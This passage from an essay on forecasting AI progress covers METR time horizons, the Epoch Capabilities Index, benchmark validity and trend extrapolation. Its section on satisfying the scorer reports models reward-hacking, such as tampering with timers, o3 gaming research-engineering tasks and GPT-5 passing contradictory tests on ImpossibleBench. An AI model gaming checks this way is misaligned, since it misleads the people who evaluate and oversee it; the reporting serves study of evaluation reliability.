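The old test barely separates the models at 120 and 150, and the model at 90 scores near the bottom of the new one. The model at 120 gets an informative score on both, so it links the two tests. Without such a model, high scores on the old test and low scores on the new one would not show how far apart the weakest and strongest models are.

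Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record, but that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees' work. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 equals a little over four months of progress.

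The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. It is therefore meaningless to call a model at 174 "3% more capable" than one at 169. Differences in ability are meaningful, but their effect on scores depends on the benchmark. A year's progress of 14 points would raise a score of 20% to about 50% on a test with a slope of 0.1, and to about 33% on a test with a slope of 0.05.

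The index also summarises each model's ability in a single number, which fits poorly when a model's abilities are uneven. No single number predicts both GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results and its robotics results well, unless the benchmarks' difficulties happen to offset the difference. The index will also rise quickly if most of the benchmarks come from areas where AI is advancing quickly, which is a more technical form of the gallery problem.

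### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability in human working time, a unit most people understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the model works. The method has five steps.

The calculation starts with how long people take to do each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, all of which a program can score. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Nguyen and Fithian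 (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current public data, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each model on each task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task for an earlier round. Each run counts as a success or a failure, after reviewers check for cases where the model passed without properly doing the task.

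Next comes the curve. For each model *j*, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to the human time *t*, in minutes:

log-odds of success = *α*ⱼ − *β*ⱼ × log₂(*t*)

Here *α*ⱼ is the model's general strength, and *β*ⱼ is how much its log-odds drop each time the task's length doubles. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of difficulty.

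METR reads the horizons off the fitted curve. At 50% success the log-odds are 0, so log₂(*t*) = *α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ. For example, a model with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 4.7, and the horizon is about 26 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by *k* doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/*k* months. Release dates are used only in this step. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, nothing in the earlier steps forces the horizons to grow exponentially, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they do not challenge.

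A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout the data. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated runs on the same tasks therefore add less information than their number suggests, and METR would learn more from additional tasks.

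The 80% horizon is stricter than the 50% horizon, but it isn't a separate measurement, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. A model that starts to succeed occasionally at long tasks gets a flatter curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short ones. Agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is therefore only modest support for either. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

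The equation also explains how the same progress can look exponential on one chart and linear on another. If *β* is 0.6 for every model, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success on every task in the suite. On a one-hour task, the success rate would rise from 50% to 65%, 77% and 86% after one, two and three doublings. A time horizon that doubles every few months can therefore describe the same improvement as an ability index that gains the same number of points every year.

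### Doubling times from seven months to 3.6

The first published estimate came from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have increased since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models they tested, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes.

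In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models and said that the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. The trend since 2019 had a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. The agreement between versions is reassuring, but it isn't a fresh replication, because they share most of their tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 170 tasks in the public data for version 1.0 and 228 for version 1.1, with 155 in common.

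A line through the version 1.1 horizons alone is much steeper. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates its doubling time at about four months. METR had not re-estimated the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so the line starts later and mostly reflects the faster recent years.

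On 20 November 2026, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement.

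| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| METR, version 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| Moss, version 1.1 models only | about 4 months | 8-fold | about 500-fold |
| Faisal, on the November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |

The last column covers the three years that a new law may take. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 multiplies the three-year forecast by nearly 30. All four estimates support the claim that horizons have grown quickly, but they give different rates, so a forecaster has to decide which years are relevant before choosing one.

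### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the equation with a flexible function:

log-odds of success = *α*ⱼ − *β* × *f*(log₂(*t*))

The function *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Its curve can bend wherever that fits the data better, provided that longer tasks never count as easier. A more elaborate version also allows individual tasks, and families of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than is typical for their length.

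They found that *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a longer task is hardly any harder for an AI model. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

To check that the bend was not an accident of these particular tasks, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Both of their statistical models predicted more accurately than a straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the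 old and new curves nearly coincide.

This criticism therefore weakens the evidence for earlier progress more than the evidence for the recent trend. In the GPT-4 era, when horizons were a few minutes long, some of the apparent progress came from a part of the scale where a small improvement in ability was enough to add minutes to the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, *α*ⱼ, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where the labels in minutes are wrong. This supports the claim that there is a rate of progress, but it is less useful for forecasting when a model will manage a task of a given length, which requires the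 labels.

The time a task takes people may also be the wrong scale for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which this time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos. They suggest that it may not be the best measure of tasks for robots.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, drops that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less robust. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR's averages include only people who succeeded at a task, and accounting for those who tried and failed raised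 the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time hardly changes. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

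The error in the level still shifts any forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by a little over four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by more than eight if it is seven months. The same error therefore shifts the date less when progress is faster. Either shift is tolerable for a law that takes three years.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but an ordinary professional would need 32 hours for the tasks recorded as taking 16. The longer tasks would then be five doublings away from the one-hour tasks instead of four, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 2.9 months.

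### Horizons beyond 16 hours

Time horizons depend on a fixed set of tasks, so they can saturate too. The 50% point is easy to locate when a model succeeds at most short tasks and fails at most long ones. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point lies near or beyond the longest task lengths tested, and researchers have to extend the fitted curve to find it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of this from February 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably, so very few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that the human times for the long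 tasks are more often guessed than measured.

An interval that wide makes a rate calculated from two neighbouring models useless. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 implies a doubling time of two months. Replacing the 12 hours with either end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time as short as about 20 days or as long as two and a half years. A line through many models is much more stable, but the most recent points, which would reveal a change of pace, are the least certain.

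Small choices in the analysis also begin to matter near the top of the suite. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This is a small change, at most about a third of a doubling, but an error that mainly affects the newest models changes the slope of the trend line as well as its height. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

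A working week is about 40 hours, far above that limit, so METR needed longer tasks. Faisal reports that the updated suite has them, and that their human times are also estimates. The result fits the faster trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was new, while a doubling time of seven months gives 24. This fit is weak evidence because the 12-hour starting point was so uncertain.

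It is also less clear what a doubling means for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has up to about 30 hours. Cotra argues that debugging a single fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project often consists of many shorter jobs, which a team of AI agents could share. If so, a task of several months may be little harder than a one-week task, and horizons could double several times while the models improved only slightly. But if long projects are harder than the sum of their parts, horizons could grow more slowly even while ability kept rising at the same pace.

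## Whether benchmark scores stand for useful ability

The argument's third premise is that benchmark scores stand for useful ability. A model's long time horizon on METR's tasks matters to a legislator only if the model can also do long stretches of somebody's job. Test designers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of arithmetic word problems, for instance, may partly measure reading.

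Like the errors in METR's human times, poor construct validity can mislead a forecaster about the level of ability or how fast it is rising. A mistake about the level shifts the forecast date by a fixed delay, while a mistake about the rate causes an error that grows every year.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed how carefully researchers had built 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. Nearly half of the definitions they gave for the abilities they tested were contested, so two people can agree on a model's score for "reasoning" and still disagree about what the model can do.

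Epoch AI has started auditing benchmarks one at a time, a programme Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that Epoch AI had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It could not grade another four because too little information about them was public. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are, but these results are a reason to check a benchmark before basing a forecast on it.

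### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in the training data and a model can memorise them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured its effect by testing models on about 1,200 new problems that matched a popular public benchmark in style and difficulty. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

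OpenAI found a more serious case in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that people had screened for quality. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem description for at least some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because contamination raised scores and faulty tests lowered them, a model's score did not show its true ability.

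Contamination can also distort the slope, because people keep discussing an old benchmark's problems online and each new model trains on more of that discussion. The usual protection is to withhold the questions, as Epoch AI did with part of FrontierMath. Open research problems such as the Riemann hypothesis offer even stronger protection, because there is no solution yet for a model to memorise.

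### Optimising for the test

Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4.

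Ratings on the site are noisy. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. If measured ratings scatter around a model's true rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points above its true rating by luck alone. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly downloadable version later came 32nd.

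The METR suite may be open to something similar. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours was based on six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. Since METR had published descriptions of such tasks, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests. There is no evidence in the argument that any developer did this. A model trained this way would be better at cybersecurity, but readers would be wrong to assume that it had improved as much at everything else.

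The mix of tasks in a benchmark matters even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. The estimated time horizon dropped by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Some of the change comes from measuring fewer models, but METR thought the new tasks probably also had a slightly different spread of difficulty. This is uncomfortable for forecasters because the estimated rate of progress changed when METR revised the test, although METR was trying to improve it and had no reason to favour a faster trend.

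### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

An automatic scorer checks for some sign that a model has done the task, such as a passed test or a short running time. A model may produce the sign without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program faster can tamper with the timer instead.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes (2025) reported for METR that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on METR's wider set of software tasks. The model could often see the scoring code on the research-engineering tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

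*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating unmistakable by altering the tests for software problems to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions will always fail, so any pass means it cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version.

Newer models are still finding loopholes in benchmarks. In October 2026 Stewart noted that GPT-6 Astra had discovered a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. If stronger models found more loopholes and nobody noticed, the slope would be inflated. METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates a time horizon, so its horizons are less exposed to this problem than scores from an unreviewed leaderboard. However, reviewers can only correct the cheating they recognise.

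### Tasks cleaner than real work

Even a test without these faults can be easier than a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In most jobs, people rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as success. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than experienced staff.

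That difference can be large. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times could therefore be between half an hour and two hours based on maintainers' times. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this gap equals 8 to 15 months of progress.

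Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for messiness, using features such as whether a mistake can be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks but had improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. METR later found exponential trends in other domains too, at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On this evidence, benchmarks are more likely to misstate the level of useful ability than its rate of improvement, though even METR's messy tasks had to be tidy enough to score.

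### Developers with and without AI

The most direct test of usefulness is to give people real work and compare their results with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 bug fixes, features and other jobs on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each job, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

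The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys in which people report their own gains may therefore be unreliable.

The trial's result conflicts less with the benchmarks than it first seemed to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes, and the jobs in the trial took around two hours on average, so METR's curve implies it would have failed at most of them, even before allowing for the developers' advantage in knowing their projects. The trial measured how useful one generation of tools was to one group of developers, so it can't show whether usefulness was rising as fast as the horizon.

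METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up study that was meant to supply the second data point. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning participants were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). But some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI presumably helps these people and tasks most, so the true benefit was probably larger. METR believed that developers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier but considered the data too weak to say how much. It has since been looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

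### When maintainers judge the code

Another way to check a benchmark is to have people assess work that has already passed its tests. In a 2025 update, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge into the projects. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests. METR estimated that fixing the passing solutions would take someone 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. A score of 0% for finished work would therefore understate the value of these drafts, which could save about two-thirds of a developer's time.

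Whitfill and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without relying on the automatic score. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, they also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After correcting for this, Whitfill and colleagues found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to comments.

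Whitfill and colleagues also found that the maintainers' approval rate rose almost ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. The evidence for this difference was weak, and growth measured in percentage points depends on the starting level. Still, this is one of the few comparisons between a benchmark and human judgement of the same work over several generations of models, and it tentatively suggests that useful ability is improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

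### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Tests like these still involve code, which a person can run. In November 2026, METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile completely, unless borderline work still falls short of being useful in practice.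 The staff's verdict on usefulness describes the models' level of ability. The change in rating points to improvement, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to work out a rate.

The arguments came from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which METR (2026) also used when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Experts scored each argument, and a model does well if its scores are close to theirs. The test has a weakness as a measure of philosophical ability, because the experts may be wrong, and a model that judged the arguments better than they did would lose points. Current models are not yet good enough for this to matter much.

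Poor judgement has also appeared in ordinary research tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. By autumn, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

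Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion when it tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart's short answer to whether AI could automate Epoch AI is "not yet".

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that company data had shown the best-known benchmark trends to be badly misleading. Naam compared the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks imply for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The leading model on 1 September had an implied length of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the internal figures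 at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. This claim matters more for forecasting because it concerns the rate of growth.

The OpenAI figures come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI grouped its researchers' tasks by how long a person would need and estimated how often coding agents finished them without human intervention. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the results for two of the groups, which are enough to calculate rough time horizons. The last two rows of the table come from placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a METR-style curve through the two points.

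| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles in about five months, within the range of METR's published trends, while the implied 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half. Yet both rows come from the same four success rates, all of which show large gains.

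The 80% horizon barely moves because agents improved more on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. This makes the October curve flatter, so extending it to short tasks gives a pessimistic prediction. METR described the same problem with its own 80% horizons in January. The 80% figures here are extrapolations far below two hours, so success rates on shorter tasks could change them substantially. They happen to be close to Naam's 12 minutes.

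Slow growth at 80% reliability could still be real. An agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks needs someone to check its work, even if it sometimes completes a day-long one. But Naam's finding is about reliability on short tasks, and the first two rows of the table contradict reading it as evidence that AI has hardly improved at OpenAI's research work.

### Are the quantities alike?

Naam's ratios compare a benchmark measure with a different kind of quantity. For the benchmark measure, Naam used time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR had not measured all the models directly. Any error in converting index scores into hours therefore causes an error in the ratios.

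OpenAI and METR may also measure hours differently. METR times people who know little about the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI would assign the same task a much shorter length than METR would. Adjusting for the 5-fold to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

A failure in METR's suite also means something different from a failure in a company. METR removes broken tasks, but researchers in a company sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible or that they no longer want. If one request in ten is like this, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On the October curve above, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. And if a researcher steps in to save time, the run doesn't count as a success "without human intervention",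 even if the agent would have finished.

Together, the corrections for context and for impossible requests would produce a ratio of about 14 to 51, so they could explain all of Naam's ratio of 33. The true corrections may well be smaller. The first is based on a handful of issues in METR's software, and the second on a made-up rate of one in ten. Part of the gap is probably a real difference between tidy tasks and messy work, which METR has warned about since it first published time horizons. Naam is right that nobody should read 26.7 hours on a benchmark-based chart as 26.7 hours of a researcher's job.

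The mix of tasks also makes the trend harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The average success rate will therefore change whenever researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, described agents handling increasingly complex work. If the tasks within each group were getting harder, the table understates the improvement.

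In the same September report, OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true even though the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% counts only work done without intervention. A legislator who saw only the declaration would think the system far more capable than one who saw only the success rate.

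Google's figures come from its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google concluded there that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved in the parts it was automating. This supports Naam's general picture, but research speed is not the same as task length. Better agents may add little speed if experiments have to wait for computing time. OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of agents' work suggested. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents. They evidently find the agents useful, though they don't pay the charges themselves.

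### Are hard-to-verify tasks improving more slowly?

Even a 33-fold gap would be compatible with fast progress. If horizons at work were 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grew at the same pace, they would trail by five doublings, which is 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or almost three years at seven months. A forecaster who knew the size of the gap could add this delay to a forecast based on benchmarks.

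The harder objection is that AI improves faster at some kinds of task than others. A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked quickly and accurately, like a sum or a program with tests. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a computer can score the attempts, so models may have improved much faster at mathematics and coding than at tasks that need judgement. If so, a trend fitted to verifiable tasks would give the wrong rate of progress for most of the economy.

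The writer Benjamin Todd thinks this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) collects evidence of rapid improvement in areas usually considered hard to verify, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind in them. It also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

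The examples vary in how well they support this. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Legal work involves judgement, but the benchmark needs a scoring rule, so it may leave out the parts of the job that are hardest to score. Todd also cites a threefold rise in spending on AI for law in 2026, and an estimate that books with substantial AI-written text bring in about 10% of book revenue. Those figures show that people are buying the products, but low prices or heavy marketing could explain that as well as improved quality could.

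Todd's evidence on research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments, is stronger. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same performance, and according to Todd the models began to improve faster around the start of 2026. Because the coding agent stayed the same, this gain cannot be merely better programming. But each experiment had a measurable goal, so the test did not cover deciding which goals are worth pursuing, which is where METR saw Mythos 5 go wrong.

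LMCA comes closest to a task without a checkable answer. Models have improved at it steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028, according to Todd. METR's finding that models fall short of people on the same dataset doesn't contradict this, because it describes their current performance. However, scoring someone else's argument may be much easier than writing a good one. Todd mentions similar progress on a test that is closer to producing ideas, in which models comment on research notes about AI safety and people grade the comments.

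Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. A legislator interested in routine software work can therefore put more trust in the trend in benchmark scores than one whose law depends on AI setting its own research direction. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends in that kind of judgement to remain difficult to establish because there is so little data.

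## Whether a past trend supports a forecast

The argument's fourth premise is that progress will continue at the same rate. Past gains alone support forecasts a few months ahead reasonably well. Forecasts several years ahead depend heavily on which curve the forecaster fits and where the data start.

### Which pattern will continue?

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Experience can't justify it, because using experience as evidence about the future already assumes that resemblance. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume. But the problem is no reason to distrust AI forecasts in particular, since it applies equally to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. It also applies to the forecast that AI will stall because earlier technologies did.

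The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem in the 1950s that matters more to forecasters. Even if everyone agrees that patterns continue, they still have to decide which pattern they have seen. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after that date will be green if the first pattern continues, but blue if the second does.

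The same goes for AI. If a measure of AI progress has doubled every seven months, the record fits continued doubling and doubling that stops tomorrow equally well. It may also fit an S-shaped curve that levels off next year. Most people would dismiss the sudden stop as contrived, but the S-shaped curve is a serious alternative because plenty of real growth follows one.

Goodman's solution was to prefer descriptions that people have already used successfully in other predictions. This suggests that technology forecasters should check how often similar trends have continued elsewhere.

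### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped one, starts out almost exactly like an exponential. It gains most per year at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then levels off. In this invented example, a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period:

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
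| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four periods, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 1.5% below the curve with no ceiling, so it is very hard to infer the ceiling from the data. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly, and needs only the value at period 4 to calculate the ceiling. A measurement of 15 gives a ceiling of 225, a measurement of 15.5 gives 465, and a measurement of 16 gives no ceiling.

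METR mentions this problem when it explains that it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. It also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. That is a good reason to doubt that a ceiling is very close, but a slowdown would give only a late warning. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 doesn't fall one doubling behind the exponential until period 10, when it has one more doubling left. METR's 95% intervals for recent models extend about a factor of two in each direction, so a shortfall of one doubling would be hard to see in any single model, though several models together would reveal it sooner.

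This problem affects short forecasts much less. A forecast of one more doubling from 13.9 at period 4 would be 14% too high, even with the ceiling of 100. A forecast of four more doublings would be about three times the actual value.

### Curves fitted to METR's time horizons
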